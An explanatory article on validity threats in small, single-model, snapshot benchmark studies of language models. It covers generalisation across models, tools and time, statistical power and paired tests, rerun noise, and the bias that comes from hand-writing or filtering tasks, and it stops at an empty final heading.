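# Validity threats in single-model, snapshot benchmark studies of language models: generalisation across models, tools and time

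## What does a study of one model at one moment claim?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text that produces text in reply to the text it receives. People can ask the same model for an answer outright or for a plan first, divide a job among several requests, or let the model operate other software. Researchers often compare two of these methods and report that one works better, often using a single model, a week or so of testing and a few dozen tasks they wrote themselves. A validity threat is a reason the conclusion of such a study might be wrong even if the researchers counted every score correctly. Many of these threats concern generalisation, meaning whether the better method would also work better on another model, with other tools or at a later date.

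### Terms

A *method* is a way of using a model, such as a prompting technique, a pipeline of several requests or the design of an agent (a program in which the model chooses its own next step). Researchers compare methods by running them on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks or questions, called *items*, with a rule for scoring the answers. The *method effect* is method A's score minus method B's score on the same items, in percentage points.

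A product name such as GPT-4 can cover several releases, including gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-0125-preview. A *model version* is one fixed release, specified by its full identifier. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share much of their design and training. The *provider* is the company that serves a model through a programming interface, and it may not have trained the model. A *snapshot study* collects all its data from particular model versions in one short period.

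On its own, a model only produces text. To let it read a calendar or send a message, a developer lists the functions it may call, with their names, descriptions and arguments, in a *tool schema*. The model replies with a request for one of the functions, and other software runs it and returns the result to the model as text. Providers offer this exchange under names such as "function calling", each in its own format. The software around the model, called the *harness* or scaffold, includes the tools, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), and the rules for how much earlier text to keep in the model's input and for retrying after an error.

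### Forty tasks, one model, one week

Suppose researchers compare two methods for tool use. The model writes a short plan before its first function call in method A and starts calling functions at once in method B. The researchers write 40 tasks by hand, such as moving a meeting to the first free hour on Friday and notifying the guests. They run both methods on every task within one week, using one model version and one provider's function-calling format. A passes 28 tasks (70%) and B passes 22 (55%), so the method effect is 15 percentage points.

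Readers can take quite different things from this result. The table runs from the narrowest claim to the widest.

| Claim | Assumption that the claim adds |
|---|---|
| A beat B in this run. | The researchers scored the tasks correctly. |
| A is better for this model on tasks of this kind. | A would lead again in a rerun (the same test with nothing changed) and on fresh tasks of the same kind, and its lead came from the method itself. |
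| A is better on other models. | The direction of the method effect does not depend on the model. |
| A is better with other tools. | The direction does not depend on the tool schema or the harness either. |
| A will be better next year. | The direction will hold for model versions that do not exist yet, inside whatever software people then put around them. |

The researchers can directly report what happened in the run, but they need statistics and a careful design to support a claim about the model and its kind of task. A lead of six tasks in 40 may or may not be enough. Any wider claim depends on conditions they never varied. They tested one model, so their data cannot show whether the effect depends on the model. Running 4,000 tasks instead of 40 would give them a much more precise estimate of the method's effect for this model, but no information about other models. A reader may still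 have good reasons to expect the result to carry over, perhaps because planning makes up for a weakness that many models share, but those reasons come from outside the study.

Statisticians call this kind of dependence an *interaction*. If A passed 29 of the same tasks on a second model and B passed 31, the method effect there would be −5 points, and the two models would differ by 20 points in how much they gain from planning. Each model's result could be sound, but it would be wrong to say "A is better" without naming the model.

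### Four types of validity

The vocabulary for sorting such problems comes from the social sciences, where people have long had to use experiments in one school or hospital to make decisions about others. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal validity, which concerns whether a treatment made a difference in the specific instance under study, from external validity, which concerns the populations, settings and variables to which the effect would generalise. Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded these to four types in 1979, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) built a theory of generalisation on the four in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. They observe that most experiments "are highly local but have general aspirations".

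Shadish and colleagues define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, which makes it a property of conclusions, not of study designs. The 40-task comparison may therefore support the claim about this model well but hardly support the claim about next year at all.

*Statistical conclusion validity*, or statistical validity for short, concerns whether an estimate from a finite and noisy sample is close to the true value. In the example, the question is whether chance could have produced the gap between 28 and 22. The answer depends heavily on what the researchers count as one observation. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language-model studies in psychology, warns against treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants, because the confidence intervals then come out far too narrow. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with benchmarks.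 If those in the example ran each of their 40 tasks 25 times, they would have 1,000 scores per method but still only 40 tasks. For a claim about models in general, the relevant count is the number of models, which is one in this example.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the method caused the difference, since even a reliable difference can have another cause. Perhaps the researchers ran B on Monday and A on Friday, and the provider changed the model on Wednesday. Lin lists such silent updates among the threats to internal validity, along with comparing conditions at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The researchers may also have spent days improving the prompt for their own new method and minutes on the rival's. Alternating runs of A and B, with the same settings and equal effort on both prompts, removes most of these explanations.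 Internal validity is the easiest of the four types of validity to secure in such a study, because the researchers control nearly everything except the provider.

*Construct validity* concerns whether what the researchers did and measured fits the general terms they use to describe it. Shadish and colleagues discuss a hospital experiment in Montreal in which nurses gave patients a short course before surgery, with some basic facts about the operation and a tour of the building. The natural label for the treatment is "patient education". If only the facts had helped recovery and the tour had done nothing, that label would be too broad. Method A raises the same difficulty. Its prompt asks for a plan, but it is also longer than B's and makes the model produce more text before it acts, and either of these might account for the gain. The researchers would also like to call the outcome "tool use",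 but they measured the pass rate on 40 tasks they invented themselves.

*External validity* concerns whether a cause-and-effect relationship holds for units, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those in the study. Shadish and colleagues sometimes add time to this list, since it can vary independently of the rest. Generalising can also mean going from one narrow case to another. In their example, a preschool programme worked for one group of poor children in Memphis, and a reader wonders whether it would work for a different group in Dallas. Similarly, a company that has settled on one model for good reasons may care a great deal whether a study's findings hold for other tools, and not at all whether they hold for other models.

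A result can depend on conditions that researchers do not recognise, as a case from medicine shows. In the late 1990s a team in Boston reported that a new drug, Endostatin, shrank tumours. Other respected laboratories could not repeat the result, even with drug supplies from Boston, until their scientists travelled there and learned how to make, store, handle and inject it. Shadish and colleagues conclude that the drug was only one part of a set of conditions that its discoverers did not fully understand. A prompting method may similarly depend on a retry rule in the harness or the wording of a tool description, which researchers may not think to report.

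### An effect relative to one model

In June 2026 König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, carried the four types over to research on how to train large models. They start from the *training recipe*, written ψ, which covers every controllable part of training, including the model's architecture, its data and the random seeds. A treatment *a* is a change to the recipe, and *y* is an outcome such as a benchmark score. The effect of the treatment is

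τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where E stands for the expected value and ∅ for the recipe without the change. What matters here is the ψ after the semicolon. The definition gives an effect for one recipe and leaves open whether any other recipe has the same one. External validity then becomes an equation, τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), which may be true or false for each new recipe ψ′. König and colleagues cite work in which it fails: the choice of training data that looks best under one set of training settings can lose when other settings change. They add that experiments on small stand-in models cannot by themselves establish whether the results carry over to large ones. Somebody has to run further experiments at the larger scale.

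Their treatments alter how a model comes into being, whereas A and B leave the model as it is, so the definition needs a small change before it fits the 40-task example. Let *m* be the model version, *s* the tool schema and *h* the harness. Then

τ(A, B; m, s, h) = E[pass rate with A | m, s, h] − E[pass rate with B | m, s, h],

for tasks of a given kind. The researchers have one estimate of this quantity, 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, for one combination of *m*, *s* and *h*. The claim about other models changes *m*. The claim about other tools changes *s* and usually *h* as well. The claim about next year may change all three, and if the researchers gave only a product name, *m* may change without anyone noticing.

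The equation is stricter than most practical purposes require. Someone choosing between A and B needs the effect to stay above zero, or above the gain that would justify the extra planning, but it does not have to be 15 points everywhere. Shadish and colleagues argue that the contingencies that matter most are usually those that reverse the sign of an effect. They note that policymakers will often back a measure that helps some groups more than others, so long as it rarely does harm. By that standard, the advice to use A still holds if the effect drops from 15 points to 5 on a second model, but not if it changes to −5. The table of claims above uses this weaker requirement, which is still an assumption that a study of one model does not test.

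Testing many models does not entirely remove the difficulty. König and colleagues point out that an average effect over many recipes matches the effect for a particular recipe only if the effect is much the same for all of them. Similarly, planning could help on average across ten models but harm two of them, and the average would then be of little use to someone who has one of those two.

In their framework, König and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a benchmark measures what it should, because that problem would remain even in an ideal experiment. It is, however, a large part of the worry with hand-written tasks. They also concede that the line between external and construct validity can be blurred, and the tool schema is a borderline case. If the researchers claim that A helps with function calling in general, they are using one provider's format to represent it, and whether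 that format is adequate is a question of construct validity. If they claim only that A helps in this format, whether the result holds in another format is a question of external validity. In both cases, the remedy is to try another format.

### How common the problem is

The best count comes from *Chasing Shadows*, a computer security paper by Evertz, Risse and colleagues for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. It examines all 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 in which language models were central to a security question. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two reviewing each paper independently.

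The most frequent problem was failing to identify the model studied. Of the 72 papers, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify it, and nine more did so for part of their work. None of these 62 papers acknowledged the problem. This undermines even the modest claim that A is better "for this model", because readers cannot tell which model that is. Evertz and colleagues also found in their own experiments that versions sharing a name can behave differently.

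They also looked for what they call the surrogate fallacy, in which authors extend findings from specific models to other models, or to whole classes of models, without enough evidence. They found it in 34 papers (47.2%), throughout in 14, partly in 19 and probably in one. Authors discussed it in five of the 33 papers where it was definitely present. Across all nine pitfalls, authors discussed 15.7% of the instances.

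The sample includes attacks on models, defences and tools for finding software flaws, and some of the papers compare no methods, so these figures are not a rate for comparisons of methods. The papers also date from 2023 and 2024, and reporting habits may have improved since. Whether a conclusion reaches too far is partly a judgement about wording, though the double reviews give some protection against misjudgement. Still, these papers were peer-reviewed at selective venues, and small comparisons of prompting techniques, many of which are never reviewed, are unlikely to do much better.

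A second survey, *The Hidden Methodological Layer* by Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026), examined 50 software engineering studies from 2020 to 2025 in which researchers used language models, for example to classify problem reports or to screen papers for a review. The researchers mentioned at least one threat to validity that came from the model for 30 of the 69 such uses (43.5%). Gomes and colleagues sorted these passages into 33 threats. Ten concerned wrong labels or classifications. Two, both from the same study, concerned dependence on the particular model or its fit to the subject. Only one of the 33 counted as a threat to external validity.

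The 50 papers reported 62 uses of a model, 38 of them ChatGPT, so the low number cannot be explained by studies guarding against the risk by using many models. Gomes and colleagues suspect that researchers overlooked the risk. They also give a partial, innocent explanation: where researchers check a model's labels against a reliable reference, a different model might have changed little. This defence does not apply to a study that concludes that A beats B, because there the model's behaviour is the finding.

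Some papers do state this limit. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of how models write code after software libraries have changed, tested eleven models from four families and still cautioned that other families and later models might behave differently. That caution applies much more strongly to a comparison on one model. It does not indicate how often a result reverses when the model changes, which only tests on more models can show.

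## How much can a small benchmark settle, even for the model tested?

In the 40-task comparison, A passed 28 tasks and B passed 22. If a difference of six tasks is too small to show that planning helps this model, it matters little whether planning also helps other models.

### Two sources of chance

The researchers wrote 40 tasks but could have written 40 others of the same kind, and some sets would have suited A better. The model is a second source of chance: on the same task it may pass once and fail the next time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the usual starting point on this subject, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population and splits the variance of an average score accordingly:

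Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here n is the number of items, x is the model's long-run pass rate on an item, and σ² is the variance of its results when it answers one item repeatedly. Var(x) measures how much items differ in difficulty, and E[σ²] is the average of σ² over items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls Var(x) data noise and E[σ²] prediction noise.

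Adding items reduces both parts of the variance. Running every item K times and averaging the results divides only the second part, E[σ²], by K. In one of Miller's examples, pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two runs per item then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

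Data noise matters unless a reader cares only about these particular 40 tasks, and hardly anyone does, since the tasks stand for a kind of work. Wang imagines one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52, both with perfectly repeatable answers. Rerunning the same questions would always reproduce the two-question lead, but on a fresh set of 100 questions each total would typically move by about five, so the lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

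### Comparing the methods task by task

The totals of 28 and 22 leave open which tasks each method passed. Suppose the results were these:

| | B passed | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A passed | 18 | 10 |
| A failed | 4 | 8 |

A *standard error* is how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the true value. A's 70% has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40), or 7.2 points, and B's 55% has one of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or 7.9 points. If the methods had been tested on different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(7.2² + 7.9²), or about 10.7 points.

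Methods A and B faced the same 40 tasks, so the researchers can estimate the difference more precisely by scoring each task +1 if only A passed, −1 if only B passed and 0 otherwise. The average is (10 − 4) / 40 = 0.15, the 15-point method effect. The squared scores average 14 / 40 = 0.35, and subtracting 0.15² leaves a variance of 0.3275. The standard error is √(0.3275 / 40), about 9.0 points. This is smaller than when the two methods' scores are treated separately, because a hard task lowers both scores and that shared difficulty cancels in the difference. The improvement is modest here because the two methods' results are only weakly correlated across tasks (0.29). Wang reports a larger improvement for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 points to count as significant when the scores are treated separately,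 8 points when they are paired, and 2 to 4 points when they are paired and averaged over many runs.

An approximate 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is 15 ± 17.7 points, or about −3 to 33. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true effect. The results are therefore compatible with planning being anything from slightly harmful to very helpful.

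McNemar's exact test supports the same conclusion. It excludes the 26 tasks on which both methods had the same outcome, because they favour neither. If A and B were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of the other 14 tasks. A could win 10 or more of them in 1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 1471 ways out of 2¹⁴ = 16,384, a probability of 0.090. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in B's favour gives a p-value of 0.18. To get below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, A would have needed to win at least 12 to 2, since 11 to 3 gives 0.057. These 40 tasks therefore don't establish that one method is better, or that the two are equally good.

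### How many tasks would be enough?

*Power* is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller's formula for the number of items, with one run of each method per item, reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, 0.84 from the 80% power, V is the variance of the per-task differences and δ is the effect to be detected. In the example, n = 7.85 × 0.3275 / 0.15², or 114. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of requests in twelve languages, uses a close relative of this formula with the share of items on which the two systems disagree in place of V. That share is 0.35 here, which gives 122. So the researchers need about 120 tasks, three times what they wrote, and the exact test is slightly more demanding still. With 40 tasks, it would detect a true effect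 of 15 points only about 27% of the time.

The PolyRoute version is convenient for planning, because researchers can often guess how frequently two methods will disagree. At 5% significance and 80% power, the smallest detectable effects are roughly these:

| Tasks | Methods disagree on 35% of tasks | Methods disagree on 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 points | none |
| 120 | 15 points | 10 points |
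| 500 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

The "none" in the first row also occurs in practice. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must repair real software. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran several coding agents on its 45 hardest tasks and found that two runs typically disagreed on about six. Even if all six favoured the same run, the difference would barely be significant. They calculate that, at this rate of disagreement, 45 tasks are too few to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of any size. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points.

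### Where the normal approximation breaks down

The interval from −3 to 33 assumes that an average of many observations follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, and Miller relies on it, with examples that mostly have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, they found that the usual formula gave some models intervals extending above 100% and others intervals of zero width. A would also get a zero-width interval if it passed all 40 tasks, because its standard error would be √(1 × 0 / 40) = 0. That would imply that A was certain to keep passing. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, would run from 91% to 100%.

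Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracies, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. At 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed items, also did so too rarely. For a single score, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian analysis starts from a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the results, and can also give the probability that A is better than B. For paired comparisons, only the Bayesian intervals achieved their stated coverage in the simulations. This test somewhat favoured them, because the true accuracies came from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. With a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally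 still did no worse than the normal ones.

The normal approximation is less reliable when there are few disagreements. With 10 against 4, it gives almost the same result as Newcombe's interval for paired proportions, which runs from about −3 to 32 points and which Liu and Han use alongside McNemar's exact test. Suppose instead that A alone passed five tasks and B alone passed none. The normal approximation then gives an interval from about 2 to 23 points, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value is 0.06. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying the same documents, uses the exact test because some of its counts of disagreements are small.

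Comparing more than two methods also raises the risk of a false positive, because each extra test adds another chance of one. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false "winner" 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On 1,497 real exam questions, five of the 15 pairs among six models differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing for any difference among the models, then running corrected tests on the pairs. The same calculation applies when comparing four prompts on one model.

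### Tasks that resemble one another

All these formulas treat the tasks as independent. People who write 40 tasks by hand may think of ten situations and write four variants of each, and if planning helps with one variant, it will probably help with the others. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. If ρ were 0.5 for ten clusters of four, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 40 tasks would give as much information as 16 independent ones.

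For a method effect, ρ must describe the per-task differences between A and B. Taking those differences partly cancels the difficulty that variants share, but it doesn't cancel any shared benefit from planning. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences, which sums the products of deviations within each cluster. The correction can be large for ordinary scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

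Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew many samples of the same size from existing benchmarks to measure how much precision is lost when problems share a source. The score on 100 school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across samples when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Software tasks from one repository resemble each other much less than variants of one template do, but 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories still gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

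A clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu resampled whole clusters to build 95% intervals, and these contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Two repositories are too few to show how much repositories vary. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark, but a new benchmark has none. Its writers are better off writing 40 different situations, although how people choose tasks raises other problems.

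### Running the same thing again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured prediction noise directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, unchanged, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

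Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change the choice when two words are almost equally probable. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged over a phrase. One run searched a single file and produced a broken repair, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change the behaviour being measured. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended setting and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

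Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to a lead on those 500 tasks. A claim about software repair in general would also have to account for data noise.

Scores vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5.3 points on 40 tasks of similar difficulty. The standard deviation of the difference between two methods, each run once, is then about 7.5 points, or three tasks, which is half of A's lead. Two runs can also have similar totals but differ on many individual tasks. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed engineering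 problems in one run and eight in the next, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. Two runs of A might likewise have differed on some of the 14 tasks that separate A from B.

Averaging over reruns can therefore help a good deal. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. If prediction noise made up two thirds of the variance in the example, running each method ten times per task would reduce the standard error from 9.0 points to 5.7. An average lead of 15 points would then have an interval from about 4 to 26, enough to conclude that planning helps this model. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error only to 5.3, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the choice of tasks.

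### Picking the winner

Researchers often try many prompts and keep the best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how repeatable that choice is. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), and ran them on three small open models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B). For each model and benchmark, they drew five random subsets at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 200 questions) and ranked the prompts on each subset. The models always output their most probable next word, so the rankings changed mainly because the questions did.

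With 50 questions, the prompt that came first most often did so in only two of the five subsets on average. With 200 questions, the average rose only to 2.2. The rankings as a whole became more stable. For Qwen on MMLU, the rank correlation between subsets rose from 0.56 to 0.86, but four different prompts still came first across the five subsets of 200. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt came first in every subset of 200. Five subsets give only a coarse measure, and Du and colleagues point out that the changes occur mainly among prompts with similar scores, where a wrong choice makes little difference. The poor prompts could be identified consistently. A small benchmark can therefore show which prompts to avoid much more reliably than which of the 20 is best.

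The winning prompt's score also tends to be too high, because ranking first usually involves some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that luck inflated the scores of the top entries on 14 model leaderboards by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

Selecting results for significance inflates them in the same way. If the true benefit of planning is 15 points, most 40-task studies will fail to detect it, and those that reach significance will report about 26 points on average, because smaller leads seldom pass the test. Someone who then planned a replication to detect 26 points would conclude that 40 tasks were enough, and would probably fail to repeat the finding. The distortion grows as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled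 Trial* (2026) cites Gelman and Carlin's calculation for a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. Liu and Han found a milder case even with 445 tasks. All three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in one run, but in the next run one trailed another by a significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, that gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

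### More data about the same model

With enough tasks and reruns, researchers can make the interval as narrow as they like. If the 15-point effect held across 4,000 independent tasks, with the same rate of disagreement, the interval would run from about 13 to 17 points. Even that interval would describe only this model, because the variance in Miller's formula covers variation in the tasks and the model's answers, not differences between models.

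## What changes when researchers write and select the tasks by hand?

The statistics for the 40-task comparison treated the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, but the researchers thought of the situations, chose the tools, wrote the tasks and kept the ones they liked. The standard error therefore describes only how far the result would typically move if the same people wrote another 40 tasks in the same way. To claim that the result generalises to users' actual requests, the researchers have to argue that their tasks resemble those requests, and a narrower confidence interval does not support that argument.

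### Whose tasks the average describes

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that a plain average gives every item equal weight. That is right only if each kind of item is as common in the benchmark as in the use a reader has in mind, and readers have different uses in mind. Suppose 24 of the 40 tasks need several dependent steps and 16 need a single function call:

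| Kind of task | Tasks | Only A passed | Only B passed | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps | 24 | 9 | 1 | +33.3 points |
| Single call | 16 | 1 | 3 | −12.5 points |
| All | 40 | 10 | 4 | +15 points |

The overall effect is 0.6 × 33.3 − 0.4 × 12.5 = 15 points. If only 20% of a company's requests need several steps, the effect for that company is 0.2 × 33.3 − 0.8 × 12.5, or about −3 points, and B looks slightly better. The groups here are too small to give reliable estimates, but even with 4,000 tasks in the same 60:40 mix, the overall effect would still not reflect the company's mix of requests.

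Siska and colleagues tested how much model rankings depend on the weight given to each benchmark item, using four benchmarks and 8 to 14 models on each. When they set the weights according to how similarly the models performed on different items, some models moved by as many as five places. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights. The top two models on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, swapped places in about half of them, while on a news summarisation benchmark almost no pair swapped. Random weights probably understate how much rankings could change in real use, because they rarely favour one kind of item consistently. They mostly reproduce ordinary sampling error, whereas real users' tasks differ from a benchmark's items in systematic ways.

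### How researchers choose items in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. 29 experts made the final selection and coded each paper. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are approximate.

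Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered concepts that have no agreed definition among experts. The most common source of items was writing new ones by hand (43.3%). Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling (taking whatever data were easily available), and 27.0% relied on it partly. More than half (55.2%) at least partly mapped out the kinds of task and picked items to cover them. This is a sensible alternative to random sampling, but it doesn't ensure that each kind of task appears as often as it does in real use.

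The benchmark was a main product of these papers. Researchers who write 40 tasks to try out a new prompt have less reason to sample carefully.

### Tasks that suit the authors' method

People who have spent months on a planning method will naturally think of tasks that need planning. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, give an unusually direct measure of how much this can matter. They tested their company's own method, in which a language model extracts the facts of a legal case and a conventional program applies the rules, against models that answered directly. They first chose three tasks from LegalBench, a public collection, because the rules had the structure their method was built for. They then drew six more at random, committing to the draw before they read the task descriptions. Pooling their results by group gives these leads for the company's method:

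| Model answering directly | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 points | 0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 points | 1.5 points |

The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 best isolates the effect of the method, because the company's system used the same model to extract the facts. On one hand-picked task, the system led Sonnet 4.6 by 41 points. Neither lead on the random tasks was statistically significant. A third model, GPT-5.4, did much worse on most of the random tasks, but this was largely because of the prompt. On one of these tasks it answered "yes" almost every time, and a simpler prompt cut the company's lead from 43.5 points to 4.5.

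Simpson and colleagues conclude that their method helps most where a rule combines several separate conditions. Their results fit that conclusion, but it applies to one kind of rule, not to legal questions in general. Researchers can detect this dependence on task type by measuring the effect separately for each type, provided the benchmark includes tasks that do not suit the method. To avoid choosing tasks that favour the method, they can ask people who do not know the methods to write the tasks, or draw from an existing pool, as Simpson and colleagues did.

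### Tasks that a model failed

Benchmark builders often discard easy tasks because they cannot distinguish between good methods. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), for example, started with 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept the groups of tasks on which three named models did worst. Such selection can make equally good methods appear to differ. Methods A and B might each pass 70 of 100 draft tasks, with 50 passed by both, 20 only by A, 20 only by B, and 10 by neither.

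| Tasks kept | Number | A passes | B passes | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Those B failed | 30 | 67% | 0% | +67 points |
| Those A or B failed | 50 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Researchers may unknowingly keep only the tasks that B failed. They may well try out their drafts with a plain prompt on the model they are using, and the plain prompt is often method B. If the failures are repeatable, reruns will not reveal the bias. Keeping every task that at least one method failed is fair to both methods but enlarges any real difference. If A alone passed 24 of 100 drafts and B alone passed 16, A would lead by 8 points on all 100 tasks but by 16 points on the 50 that remained.

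Rewriting tasks while watching one model fail has the same effect more gradually. Simpson and colleagues added harder cases to one of their test sets after seeing how models failed, and they acknowledge that the additions amplified a pattern already present in the first 48 cases. It is a warning sign if an effect is larger on the revised tasks than on the first drafts, but readers can check this only if researchers keep the drafts. The method being watched may also do better on a rerun, because some of the failures that prompted a rewrite were due to chance. Researchers can avoid both problems by finalising the tasks before running either method.

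Selecting test items that one model gets wrong tends to lower that model's scores most. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 earlier language models. Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered scores across models, but models did especially badly on sets filtered with the same underlying model, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter.

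*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a similar problem with current models. Ovcharov took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same test, so the filtering had not made the items hard to guess for models in general.

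In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the researchers instead built a set of physics problems by keeping only those that GPT-5 could solve. They warn that these problems are likely to favour GPT-5's model family, and they do not intend the set as a benchmark.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, is a prominent recent example of selecting tasks that models fail. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The writers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). They then wrote families of four related prompts based on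 the starting questions.

The filter is fairly loose. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of making at least one error in four tries. With five such models, the chance that at least one makes an error is 64%. This helps explain how the best five of the 18 models tested could still answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts.

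These failure rates are likely to exceed the rates for everyday questions, because they describe easy questions that at least one model got wrong in May or June 2026, or close variants of them. That suits the exam's purpose of finding weak spots. It would matter more if someone used the exam to compare a plain prompt with one that asks the model to check its answer, because checking has more room to help on questions chosen for their errors than on ordinary easy questions. More such questions may follow, since *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models fail.

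### Wrong answers in the key

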